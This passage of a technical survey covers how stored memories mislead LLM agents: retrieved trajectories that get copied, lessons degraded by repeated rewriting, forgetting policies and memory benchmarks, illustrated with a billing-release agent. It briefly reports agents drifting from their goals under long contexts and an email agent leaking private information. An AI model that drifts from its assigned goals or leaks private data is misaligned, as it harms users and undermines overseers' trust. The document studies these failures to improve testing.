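With full trajectories, practising the simple tasks first lowered success by 9.5 points. The search retrieved only one past episode per task, so the agent could receive an episode without cleaning instead of one that included it. Success fell by 26.1 points on tasks that the agent could not do without memory, but rose by 4.6 points on the others.

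Short lessons avoided this loss. A model wrote about three for each episode. One of them advised looking on countertops and tables first, which helps whether or not the object has to be clean. But the mixed store of trajectories still did far better than no memory, and by the end it performed as well as the lessons.

Old experience can do much more damage when the new task has the opposite goal. *STRATA* (2026) describes a task about finding living things in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. An agent without memory solved it. An agent using a memory system called Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal and followed it exactly, scoring −100 with one model and −80 with another. Adding links between opposing experiences, so that a search also returns a warning, raised the ScienceWorld score of *STRATA*'s own system from 78.7 to as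 much as 96.7.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the horizontal control reverses direction between levels 4 and 5, which the agent could not have known in advance. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent began level 5 with the direction from level 4. In two of them, it then rewrote its scripts to take the direction as a parameter instead of hard-coding it. A saved release script could also take the server's name as a parameter.

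### How readily models follow an old example

A retrieved trajectory enters the context window as a worked example that shows a request similar to the current one and the actions that handled it successfully. Repeating those actions is an easy way for the model to continue the text.

Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, measured how often agents follow an example they should reject. They wrote plausible but wrong advice for 77 tasks on simulated websites and showed it to five models at every step. The models followed the advice at the first step in 63% to 72% of tasks. When Qwen3.5-27B did so, it succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% on the same tasks without the advice. The weakest model's success rate fell by only about 2 points, but it had been only 23.4% without the advice.

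Advice about a different task on the same website changed success by at most 3 points, so the harm came from advice that seemed to fit the task rather than from the extra text. The size of the harm is less certain. Chen and colleagues chose these 77 tasks because good or bad advice had changed the result for one of two Qwen models. When they gave both models automatically written memories on all 684 tasks, one lost 1.9 points and the other gained 1.7.

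Past successes can also narrow the range of solutions a model considers. In an example from *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the history contains number puzzles that reach 24 through addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The next puzzle gives the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1, and requires a factorial: $4!\times1\times1\times1=24$. Gemini 3 Flash found this solution without the history but missed it when the history was in its prompt.

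The inference that the rules forbid factorials, which a person might reasonably draw from the earlier puzzles, can't fully explain these errors. For the numbers 0, 2, 2 and 8, a model with such a history answered $(8\times(2+2))-0$, which is 32. If it had only been following that rule, it should have said that it could find no solution.

Across all 1,050 test cases, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 85.2 out of 100 without memory and between 54.7 and 71.2 with five ways of supplying the history. Wang and colleagues designed every case to mislead, so these scores do not measure how often the problem occurs in normal use. On one group of cases, the model scored 92.3 without memory, 31.1 with the misleading history, and 94.4 with a history that lacked the misleading content, which shows that the history's length did not cause the drop.

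### When an agent learns from its own mistakes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied what happens when an agent's answers become examples for its later tasks. They used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks in network traffic.

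For each task, one study measured how similar the request was to those in the retrieved records, and how similar the agent's answer was to the stored answers. Averaged over the tasks so far, the two similarities rose together, a pattern the study calls experience-following. This alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar questions often have similar correct answers.

A test with AgentDriver is more convincing. Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. The agent immediately did better. When the agent stored every path it produced, the gap between the original and corrected versions widened during the run, because the original copied old errors into new paths and then stored those too. The record "Released billing to birch, no errors" could spread in the same way.

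Choosing what to store made a large difference for two of the agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right over runs of 1,200 to 2,392 tasks.

| What the store kept | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed starting set | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every answer | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Answers approved by a language model | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| The same, with unhelpful records deleted | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
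| Correct answers only | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with unhelpful records deleted | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

EHRAgent and AgentDriver did worse when they stored every answer than when they stored nothing new, even though storing every answer expanded their memories from 100 and 180 records, respectively, to more than 2,000. What CIC-IoT Agent added to its memory made little difference.

The rule for deletion looks at how well the agent did on the tasks for which it retrieved a record:

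$$f_i>n\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{f_i}\sum_{m=1}^{f_i}\Phi(q_m,e_m)\le\beta$$

Here $f_i$ is the number of times the agent has retrieved record $i$, and $\Phi$ scores the agent's answer $e_m$ to each task $q_m$ for which it retrieved the record. After more than $n$ retrievals, the software deletes the record if the average score is at most $\beta$. It could therefore delete a helpful record because the record is about a difficult kind of task, on which the average score is low.

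With correct scores, the deletion rule improved all three agents. Xiong and colleagues found that the deleted records had often resembled the new request but led to answers unlike the stored ones, a problem they call misaligned experience replay. They describe such records as outdated or irrelevant, but the kinds of task did not shift over time in this experiment, so it is better evidence for removing poor examples than for removing expired ones. When they did introduce a shift, by sorting the tasks into three groups and running the groups one after another, results stayed close to those without it.

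When a language model did the scoring, the same rule lowered CIC-IoT Agent's performance by 7.6 points. The correct scores came from an answer key that stood in for a human reviewer, and few working agents have such a key. In the 2026 version of the paper, Xiong and colleagues argue that the results of later tasks can serve as quality labels without extra annotation. That works only if the agent can tell whether the later tasks succeeded, and a release to birch would look like a success.

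### A few records that do most of the harm

*When Memories Collide*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested agents on a stream of tasks that moves from one domain to another, so that memories from the earlier domain can interfere with tasks in the later one. It found that a minority of records caused most of the interference, as theories of associative memory predict.

The paper's remedy, Associative Interference-aware Memory (AIM), tracks how much interference each record causes and uses an adaptive gate to control what the memory contributes. It also encodes each record sparsely, with only a few active features, so that records from different domains overlap less. AIM had the highest accuracy of the systems tested when the store was heavily loaded, and sparse encoding greatly reduced interference between domains.

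But in follow-up experiments on another model, most of the benefit came from the tally, which is stronger evidence for tracking each record's effects than for the theory behind the encoding. Irrelevant text also did less harm in some domains than in others, so a gate tuned on billing releases might be too strict or too lax for hospital records.

### Lessons that go wrong in the rewriting

Xiong and colleagues' experiments left the agent's records as it had written them. In consolidation, a model repeatedly rewrites past trajectories into a smaller set of lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that consolidation often helps at first and then does harm. In ScienceWorld, scores rose for about 20 updates and then fell, sometimes below the score without memory. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate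 was 20% without memory, 64% with lessons from 8 examples, and 20% again with lessons from 128.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The model had solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle.

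The paper's abstract and Zhang's web page of the same name say that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles, but the detailed results give a success rate of about 54%, so it failed on about 46%.

A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation, and 38.5% after ten. The drop from the first round to the tenth is the safest comparison, because choosing puzzles the model had already solved inflates its score without memory relative to a repeat test.

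The performance of more recent models also declined when they managed their own lessons as coding agents and could freely revise and delete them. The table gives their accuracy on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The drops from the best score are somewhat exaggerated, because the best of several measurements is partly luck. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its score without memory, while GPT-5.5 finished 10 points below its own.

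### What rewriting removes

Lessons tend to lose the details about when they apply. On the web page, Zhang shows an entry from ScienceWorld advising that a heat source may be necessary to change the state of a substance, which is right for melting but wrong for freezing. The first version of another entry, about recolouring the largest object in a grid, named "max size" as the property to look for. The fiftieth version referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a solver could not tell from it what to measure.

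The model writes each version after reading its previous one, so a mistake in one version can affect all the later ones, even if every new trajectory is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this contributes by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do at each update.

| Update method | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0 |
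| Add or delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the original trajectories | 76.6 |

Hiding the old lessons while the model wrote new ones raised accuracy by 20 points. Much of the damage therefore came from earlier lessons shaping later ones. Accuracy was still 6.6 points lower than with the original trajectories, because the first summary had already omitted some information.

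A lesson can also be wrong from the start. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) found agents that credited success to the wrong cause. For example, they recorded a search as a good strategy when it had wasted most of the budget. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) describes a similar mistake by an agent that rewrites its own instructions. After two failures, the agent adopted a rule to always check its own groups and projects before looking at public ones. The rule improved its average score, but the agent then failed a task it had previously finished in five actions by opening a public project on its starting page.

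### Why a wrong lesson is different from interference

Dates, better search or a clearer boundary between tasks can reduce interference when the right record is still intact, but they can't repair a lesson that is false or no longer states when it applies.

Suppose a model merges the billing and reporting releases into one lesson, "copy the files and restart the service". If the agent has discarded the original trajectories, its store no longer contains the pause for overnight jobs. Deleting the faulty lesson would stop it from misleading the agent, which might be enough for puzzles that GPT-5.4 can solve unaided, but it would not recover a step that the agent could only have learned from experience.

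The closest human parallel, closer than the word-pair experiments, is the way memories change when people retell them, which Frederic Bartlett described in 1932. Zhang and colleagues also draw this comparison. An agent has an advantage over people because it can keep an exact copy of the original and check the lesson against it.

The two problems can also occur together. Zhang and colleagues ran an agent through 15 ScienceWorld tasks, once with lessons from the current task only and once with lessons from all the tasks so far. The agent scored 203 points lower in total with the combined lessons. A language model classified lessons as overgeneralised about five times as often in the combined set, but the agent also had more lessons from other tasks to confuse with the right ones.

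### When stored experience helps

Full trajectories of past tasks can help agents a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues put them in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 54% to 90%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 79% to 92%. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, GPT-5.4-mini gained 7 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 2.

This seems to conflict with Hu, Long and Wang's finding that short lessons transfer more safely than trajectories. But each of their lessons summarized a single episode and was never rewritten. They also found that trajectories did better by 15 points when the store held only the right kind of task. Together, the studies suggest keeping full trajectories for tasks that follow the same procedure, and using lessons written once from a single episode when the procedure may differ.

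Keeping memories of different kinds of task apart also helps. Zhang and colleagues got better lessons when a model summarised each family of tasks separately. *LifeMem* (2026), which groups trajectories by workflow, reports less negative transfer than a memory that mixes them. For the billing agent, this means grouping releases by the steps they require, since grouping them by wording would put billing and reporting together.

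The agent also needs to check that the old procedure still fits. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that most systems pass on past experience without testing whether its actions and assumptions hold for the current task. A stored check can even make matters worse. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found coding agents that relied on superficial checks from earlier tasks and missed requirements of the new one. For example, a release agent might repeat its usual billing check, confirming that the service restarted, but miss that the restart interrupted the overnight reports.

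Finally, a memory system that outperforms another may still be no better than having no memory. In one of Hu, Long and Wang's tests, set in a simulated grid of rooms called BabyAI, practising other tasks beforehand raised an agent's success rate from 32% to 47%, but the same agent scored 49% with its memory switched off. *XferAgent* (2026) reports a similar pattern on GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the paper's memory system scored 52.2%, about 4 points above no memory, but every competing memory system scored below no memory.

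## Ways to retire old memories and what they cost

Deleting the birch note would stop the billing agent from deploying there, but it would also remove the record an engineer needs to trace the fault from May. Other repairs keep the note and try to stop it from guiding the next release. They act when the agent writes a new record, while records are in storage, or when the model reads them.

### Replacing a record without erasing it

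*What Should an Agent Forget?* gives each fact a slot, a short name for the thing it describes, such as "billing server". When a newer fact has the same slot, the software marks the older one as superseded and adds a pointer to its replacement. The original observations stay in a separate history.

How well the rule works depends on the slot names. The software ignores capitalization, but it would treat "billing server" and "billing host" as different slots, and both facts would stay active. The last active entry in a slot always overrides the others, so an agent that filed "Released billing to birch" under "billing server" would also retire the dogwood entry.

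Validity dates record when each fact was true. Zep, a memory product, stores facts in a graph with their validity dates, so a new fact can supersede an old one without overwriting it. The birch note would be valid from April to July and the dogwood note from October on. A search for the current server could skip every fact with an end date, and a search for the server used in May would return birch.

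The software also has to get the dates right. When someone says "two weekends ago", the memory system built by Edogun and colleagues works out the calendar date before storing the fact. It correctly answered 71.7% of questions about when something happened, compared with 46.1% for a search of the original transcript, which led to answers such as "yesterday" and "next month". This was the system's largest gain, but these questions don't test whether dates stop an agent from using old values.

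*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared hiding old records with letting the agent choose between old and new ones, in systems that turn images and instructions into robot actions. A memory holding only the replaced record did worse than no memory, and one holding only the latest record did better than choosing between the two at reading time. Over 403 decisions, ordinary retrieval beat no memory by 5.7 points, which could be chance. A system with only the latest records and an extra check before using them beat no memory by 48.9 points. These comparisons were exploratory, and they do not show whether an agent could keep such a memory up to date by itself.

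*Supersede* (2026) suggests that agents with limited memory struggle to decide what to keep. In its tests, they often discarded a value they later needed or failed to update it. Neither larger models nor larger memories eliminated the problem. Training a small model on the task nearly doubled its accuracy on new cases, though it still made many errors.

### Records that depend on the old one

Replacing one fact can leave other records out of date. Suppose the agent has noted that releases need the access key for cedar, the server that runs billing, and has used that note in its plan for the next release. When billing moves to another server, dogwood, the agent needs to review both the note and the plan, although neither records where billing runs.

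*PACMI* handles this with links between records. The idea goes back to truth maintenance systems of the late 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason failed. In *PACMI*, a language model compares new evidence with older records and picks out any that the evidence updates or contradicts. The software then follows the links from those records and gives each record one of four states, which raises or lowers its score in later searches.

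| State | In the deployment example | Change in score, question about the present | Change in score, question about the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Billing deploys to dogwood | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Needs verification | Releases need cedar's access key | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Historical only | The old release plan | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Superseded | Billing deploys to cedar | −0.22 | +0.12 |

The cedar and dogwood notes have nearly the same similarity to the question, so a difference of 0.34 would easily put dogwood first.

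The test had 100 cases, each with six old memories and one new fact. Three of the old memories formed a chain, in which the first supported the second and the third used the second. Each case had one question about the present, one that wrongly assumed the old fact was still true, and one about the past. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Present | False assumption | Past | Overall |
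|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 95 | 28 | 100 | 74 |
| Rewriting old records in place | 100 | 47 | 42 | 63 |
| A version of CUPMem, which retires facts but does not follow links | 97 | 43 | 100 | 80 |
| A version of A-MEM, which links related notes | 100 | 71 | 100 | 90 |
| PACMI | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

Rewriting memories in place did worst overall because it erased the old values. After the system overwrote "Berlin" with "Singapore" in a note about a user's home, it could no longer answer questions about where the user had lived before.

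PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, compared with 29 for the next best method. Most of this advantage came from a check that a model runs before answering, rather than from following links. If the question assumes a superseded fact, the model adds a correction to the prompt. Without this check, errors on the 100 false-assumption questions rose from 3 to 50. Without following links, errors across all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). There were only six old memories and the prompt had room for five records, so the answering model saw most of the evidence even without links. Links might matter more in a large store.

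A working agent would have to create the links that the researchers supplied by hand, which is error-prone. In Edogun and colleagues' system, a model wrote 11,902 links between facts, and 38.8% named something not in the store, usually because the name was slightly wrong. The test also could not detect whether PACMI retires too much, because every record that depended on an outdated fact was itself outdated. In practice, a release plan written for cedar might contain steps that still apply to dogwood.

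### Fixed rules or a language model

In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, Yang (2026) examines where in a memory system a language model helps, comparing 13 configurations on 385 difficult cases. Each case stored some facts, gave a command to replace or remove one, and ran a search. A system passed if the top ten results contained the right text and none of the text it should have removed. Because the command specified the change, the system only had to find the right record and did not have to detect the change itself.

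Three systems with fixed rules passed 63% to 68% of the cases. Two of the stores reached 91.7% and 93.2% when a language model chose which records to change as the command arrived. Other systems use a model earlier, to tag or link each fact as they write it. The table compares Yang's own store, Lethe, with and without a model. It also includes A-MEM, which uses a model when it writes facts.

| Kind of case | Lethe, fixed rules | Lethe, model at the change | A-MEM, model at writing |
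|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of dated changes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same name, written differently | 5% | 92% | 100% |
| Same name in another language or script | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two names that start the same way | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Two facts in one sentence, one outdated | 0% | 78% | 0% |

Fixed rules handled dates perfectly but could not match different spellings of the same thing. Using a model when memories were written solved the spelling problem, but this approach failed when the store had to remove one of two similar names, such as "billing" and "billing-eu" where these are separate services. The cases in the last row also require a way to edit part of a record. Lethe has a command for this but passed none of these cases without a model, and the other fixed-rule systems have no such command. Excluding those cases, using a model when a memory was changed raised the pass rate from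 about 70% to between 93% and 94%.

These results call for caution because DeepSeek-V3, the model that made the changes, also drafted 253 of the cases, and Yang had an interest in Lethe doing well. However, LangGraph's store gained slightly more than Lethe, and its pass rate on the 132 handwritten cases rose from 52.3% to 98.5%. On 77 cases by outside authors, the two stores had smaller gains of 12 and 18 points. With Qwen-2.5-72B instead of DeepSeek-V3, both stores passed only about 76%. Llama-3.1-70B did not follow the required format, so the system fell back on the fixed rules.

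Using a model to update a memory store can also make the store worse. Mem0 scored 68.3% when it stored facts as given, but 43.6% when a model decided what to add, update or delete. The model tended to link the old and new facts and keep both, so the score on dated changes fell from 100% to 8%. The test used DeepSeek-V3 instead of the OpenAI model that Mem0's instructions were written for, which may have contributed to the drop.

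Yang cites a 2026 paper by Reddy and Challaram in which choosing the latest date or serial number beat asking a model to resolve the conflict. That seems to point the other way, but recognising that two records conflict is a different task from deciding which is newer. On the benchmark Reddy and Challaram used, adding a model to Yang's stores did not change any score. An agent could use a model to recognise that "dogwood now handles invoicing releases" replaces the cedar note, then use the dates to decide the order. The model calls cost about 17 cents for all 385 cases and took about two seconds per case, and searches stayed as fast as before.

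### Letting unused memories fade

Some systems don't look for replacements and instead let memories fade. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes forgetting by age, by how often the agent retrieves a record, and by an importance score that combines such signals. A common formula comes from research on human forgetting:

$$R=e^{-t/S}$$

$R$ is how much of the memory's strength remains, $t$ is the time since the agent wrote or last used it, and $S$ sets how slowly it fades. After $S$ days, 37% is left. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which describes the author's own product, bases $S$ on how often the agent has used the memory, how important it is, how many times it has been confirmed, and its emotional weight.

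Suppose the billing agent uses this formula with $S$ set at 30 days and deletes any note whose strength falls below 0.1. In January, it also saved a rule: "Never release billing on 31 December, because the accounts are closing." By the middle of November, the notes would look like this:

| Note | Days since last use | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 220 | 0.0007 |
| Birch | 130 | 0.01 |
| Cedar | 40 | 0.26 |
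| Dogwood | 5 | 0.85 |
| Year-end rule | 310 | 0.00003 |

The agent lost the year-end rule in March, nine months before needing it. It will keep the cedar note, which is wrong, until mid-December. Changing $S$ doesn't solve the problem, because keeping the rule until the end of the year requires an $S$ of about 155 days, and the agent would then keep all three old server notes too.

The problem gets worse if the software counts every retrieval as a use, as Edogun and colleagues' system does. A question about billing matches all four server notes, so each release could reset all four to full strength, and only the rule would fade.

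A more elaborate scheme appears in Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, which keeps memories in a long-term and a short-term layer:

$$v(t)=v(0)\,e^{-\lambda t^{\beta}},\qquad \lambda=\lambda_{\text{base}}\,e^{-\mu I}$$

Here $v$ is the memory's strength, $t$ is its age in days, and $I$ is its importance. The constant $\mu$ sets how strongly importance slows the fading. The exponent $\beta$ is 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term layer. With $\lambda_{\text{base}}$ at 0.1, a memory with zero importance loses half its strength in 11.25 days in the long-term layer or 5.02 days in the short-term layer. In practice, only the shorter time applies, because memories with an importance below 0.3 move to the short-term layer.

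Importance here means how relevant a memory is to the recent conversation, how often it is used and how recently it was created. The year-end rule would rate low on all three in November, so this score would not protect it.

After 30 simulated days, FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts using 55% of the storage, while Mem0 retained 78.4% using all of the storage. This is a good result for saving space, but 30 days is too short to test whether FadeMem would keep a rule that matters only once a year. Wei and colleagues also don't report results for a version without fading. Merging related memories may account for much of the benefit, since removing that step cut the score on questions that combine several facts from 29.4 to 13.6.

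When a new memory contradicts an old one, FadeMem weakens the old one further. The reduction grows with the age gap between the two memories, up to a limit. If billing moved twice in one week, the note about the first move would lose little strength. FadeMem also chose the right way to handle a contradiction in only 66.2% of cases.

Old memories can fade without being deleted. In *Oblivion* (Rana, Hung and colleagues, 2026), memories become less accessible with time, and the agent searches its memory only when it is uncertain. The weakness is that an agent preparing a release for 31 December has no reason to be uncertain if the rule has faded, so it won't search for it. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026) shrinks old memories in steps, first to a summary, then to the gist, and finally to a "tombstone" that records only that a memory existed. A tombstone would at least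 show the engineer tracing the May fault that something was missing.

That system also removes memories that resemble many others and have little value. Based on research on people, it gives more weight to new memories disturbing old ones than to the reverse, but Chattaraj and Raj found the opposite pattern in all 39 models they compared. Whichever way the weighting goes, resemblance can't show which of two memories is outdated, because each resembles the other equally.

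The safest way to protect the year-end rule is to exempt it from fading. Edogun and colleagues exempt core facts about the user, and they call this a policy decision, not a measurement. An exemption works only if a person or a model recognises, when writing the rule, that it will matter later. If the agent wrongly classed the cedar note as a core fact, the note would never fade, and only a replacement could retire it.

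Deleting memories or lowering their rank based on their results avoids some of these problems. Xiong and colleagues deleted past solutions that had led to poor answers, and the index reweighting in AMIE lowers the rank of records that are repeatedly retrieved but not useful. But both methods need a reliable way to judge what was useful, and the year-end rule has no results to judge until someone uses it.

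### Clearing what the model reads

An old record in the store does no harm if it never reaches the model. The simplest precaution is to start each task with an empty context window and load only active records about that task. A release of the reporting service would then begin without any billing notes. However, the agent loses anything it learned in the previous task and did not save. Within a single conversation, telling a model to forget earlier values hardly helps. The simulated question-and-answer reset does help, but it also sets aside facts the agent may still need.

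*Operative Contexts* argues that developers should treat this as a separate problem from storage. It distinguishes stored memory from the "operative context", the information that guides the agent's behaviour. Before acting, the agent has to decide which memories are relevant, which are uncertain or outdated, and which conflicts to raise with someone. For example, the billing agent might ask an engineer when its notes name dogwood but the last successful release went to birch.

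A more ambitious method, proposed in March 2026 in *Learning to Forget*, works inside the model. As a model reads, it saves the keys and content it has computed for earlier tokens so that it can attend to them later. This working state is called the key-value cache. The proposed method, SleepGate, periodically cleans the cache, in a process loosely based on what sleep does for human memory:

1. It gives each entry a signature for what the entry is about, and flags the entry if a later one has a similar signature.
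2. A small neural network gives each entry a retention score between 0 and 1, using the flag, the entry's age, and how much attention it has received, among other things.
3. Entries with high scores stay, entries with middling scores merge into summaries that favour the latest value, and entries with low scores go.

The cleaning starts when the model's attention becomes unusually spread out, when too many entries have flags, or after a set number of tokens.

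The experiment used a milder version, which kept every entry in the cache but lowered the attention scores of old ones. It added $5\ln r$ to the attention score of an entry with retention score $r$. At $r=0.01$, this term is −23, which cuts the entry's weight to about one ten-billionth of its original value. The model then processed the text again with these changes. This second pass may also be useful in larger models, since Zhou and colleagues found that old records leave traces in the model's representation of later text.

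The test model had 793,000 parameters, about nine thousand times fewer than Qwen2.5-7B. The researcher trained it from scratch on sequences of invented symbols in which one item kept changing its value. The table gives the percentage of questions about the item's last value that the model answered correctly.

| Number of values | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With SleepGate | 82.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 73.5 | 30.5 | 16.5 |
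| Ordinary cache | 8.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Despite the large gap, this comparison does not show how much interference SleepGate removes. The model with an ordinary cache was right only 8% of the time even with a single value (the first column), when there was nothing old to interfere. It had not learned the basic task, so its failures at 5 or 10 values are not good evidence of interference.

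SleepGate's performance also declined, and at 30 values, 62% of its answers were old ones. This was probably because the signatures were too small to tell so many similar entries apart, so the network gave some old ones high scores. The paper gives this explanation, but also suggests that the small amounts of attention left on 29 old entries might add up. If each had a retention score of 0.01, however, their combined weight would still be negligible. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a full-sized language model, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to the model's cache.

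### The deployment notes under three policies

The table compares three policies for the billing agent. The first deletes the old server note at each move, the second lets unused notes fade as in the example above, and the third marks the old note as replaced but keeps it.

| Situation | Deletion | Fading | Replacement with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release in November | Dogwood | Probably dogwood, but cedar is still in the store | Dogwood |
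| Where was billing in May? | No record | No record, unless faded notes go to an archive | Birch |
| Release requested for 31 December | Finds the rule and refuses | Has lost the rule and goes ahead | Finds the rule and refuses |
| The agent mistakes an accidental release to birch for a move | Dogwood is lost | Birch becomes the freshest note | Birch takes over, but dogwood is recoverable |
| Staff move billing to elm and tell nobody | Dogwood, wrongly | Dogwood, wrongly | Dogwood, wrongly |

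Replacement with history does at least as well as the other two in every row, but the store keeps growing, every search has to filter records by state, and the software must detect questions about the past. It also depends on matching the new record to the old one. If the agent doesn't connect "dogwood now handles invoicing releases" with the cedar note, both remain active. Deletion at each move has the same weakness, but fading would eventually remove the cedar note.

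Some records should be deleted completely, including from the history and any summaries. Yang's examples are a password that a user has changed and the data of a customer who has asked a company to erase it, which European law can require the company to do. If cedar's old access key still worked, marking it as replaced would leave a usable secret in the store.

### Six memory systems with different mistakes

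Tests of complete memory systems show how these choices combine. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) presents MEMPROBE, a test with 56 episodes and 224 questions. Each episode establishes a fact, then gives either a valid update or something the agent should not accept, such as a rumour or an old tool reading. For every memory system, Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions from what the system retrieved.

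Here, plasticity is the score on episodes with a valid update, and stability is the score on episodes where the old fact still held. The last column covers questions about a value's source.

| System | Overall | Plasticity | Stability | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 41.5 | 28.6 | 54.5 | 17.7 |
| MemoryOS | 60.3 | 54.5 | 66.1 | 33.9 |
| Graphiti | 62.5 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 41.9 |
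| LangMem | 65.2 | 63.4 | 67.0 | 46.8 |
| Cognee | 81.7 | 75.0 | 88.4 | 64.5 |
| A-MEM | 88.4 | 91.1 | 85.7 | 64.5 |

A model that read every session in full scored 88.8% overall. Of the six systems, only A-MEM matched it, and four scored more than 20 points lower. When the history fits in the context window, most of these systems would make the agent less accurate than if it read the full history.

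The overall score is the average of plasticity and stability, so agents with opposite faults can get the same score. If one billing agent had a plasticity of 90 and a stability of 60, and another had the reverse, both would score 75. The first would be more likely to treat an accidental release to birch as a real move, and the second would be more likely to keep using cedar after October. Cognee and A-MEM also have opposite strengths, though their overall scores are not equal. Cognee is slightly better at keeping valid facts, while A-MEM is much better at accepting updates.

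Graphiti and LangMem are closer, with no statistically significant difference in overall score. Graphiti, the open-source successor to Zep's community edition, recalled the previous value in 96.4% of cases, compared with 67.9% for LangMem. LangMem did better on the current value, with 80.4% to Graphiti's 66.1%. Graphiti is therefore the better choice for an engineer asking about May, and LangMem for an agent about to release. Their plasticity and stability scores barely show this difference, because both scores also count questions about sources and timing. Graphiti's result suggests that keeping a fact's history does not guarantee that the agent will find the current value.

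All six systems had trouble with sources. Even reading everything scored only 66.1%, so the questions were hard, but Mem0 did far worse. Ding and Wu checked the errors by hand and found 20 cases where the source was missing from what Mem0 retrieved, compared with 2 for A-MEM. Without a source, an agent can't tell whether "billing is on birch" came from an engineer or from its own mistaken log.

Updates split across sessions are also hard to handle. In 12 episodes, one session explained that something was changing and a later one gave the new value. An ordinary search led to the correct current value in 8.3% of these episodes, compared with 91.7% when the experimenters supplied the relevant sessions. A rule that retires a note only when a single message states the replacement would miss such changes.

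A-MEM's high score depends partly on the model that reads its notes. Ding and Wu allowed old notes to reach the model as long as it answered correctly, and A-MEM's score fell from 88.4% to 72.8% when they gave the same memories to a weaker model, Qwen3-32B. Yang's stricter test counted any old text in the results as a failure. A-MEM passed 57% of cases in that test when commands it did not support are also counted as failures.

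## What stale memories mean for testing and supervising agents

A company that tests the billing agent in January, before the agent has written any notes, won't see it deploy to an old server during the test. By November the model's weights may be the same, but the agent has four server notes and a year-end rule to act on. In Du's equations, the agent's action depends on both the model and the memory store, so a test with an empty store covers only part of the agent.

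Good results on short tests don't guarantee that an agent will stay reliable over a long run. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most models did extremely well on single-turn tests, yet many drifted from their goals under pressure from a long context. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), Zhu, Ro and colleagues tested memory systems over 50 simulated sessions. With two GPT models, an agent that searched its unedited history became 37 percentage points less accurate on facts that had never changed and were still in its store.

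Replacing the model can also damage a memory. Zhu and colleagues swapped the model at session 30 and compared this with a run that kept the original model. Stores that keep the original text lost almost nothing, but in the worst case, the share of facts lost from a repeatedly rewritten store was 64 points higher than without the swap. A company that upgrades the billing agent's model should therefore test the new model on a copy of the existing store.

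### Testing with an aged memory

Watching an agent for months doesn't show whether its memory is causing errors, because its work changes over that time too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, written as the energy company approached collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, because the messages were becoming more sensitive.

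To separate the two causes, they built the memory from the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on, and gave the agent the same 40 requests at each stage without letting it save anything. They also ran every request with no memory. They attributed a violation to the memory only if the agent answered the same request safely without memory and the unsafe content came from a retrieved record.

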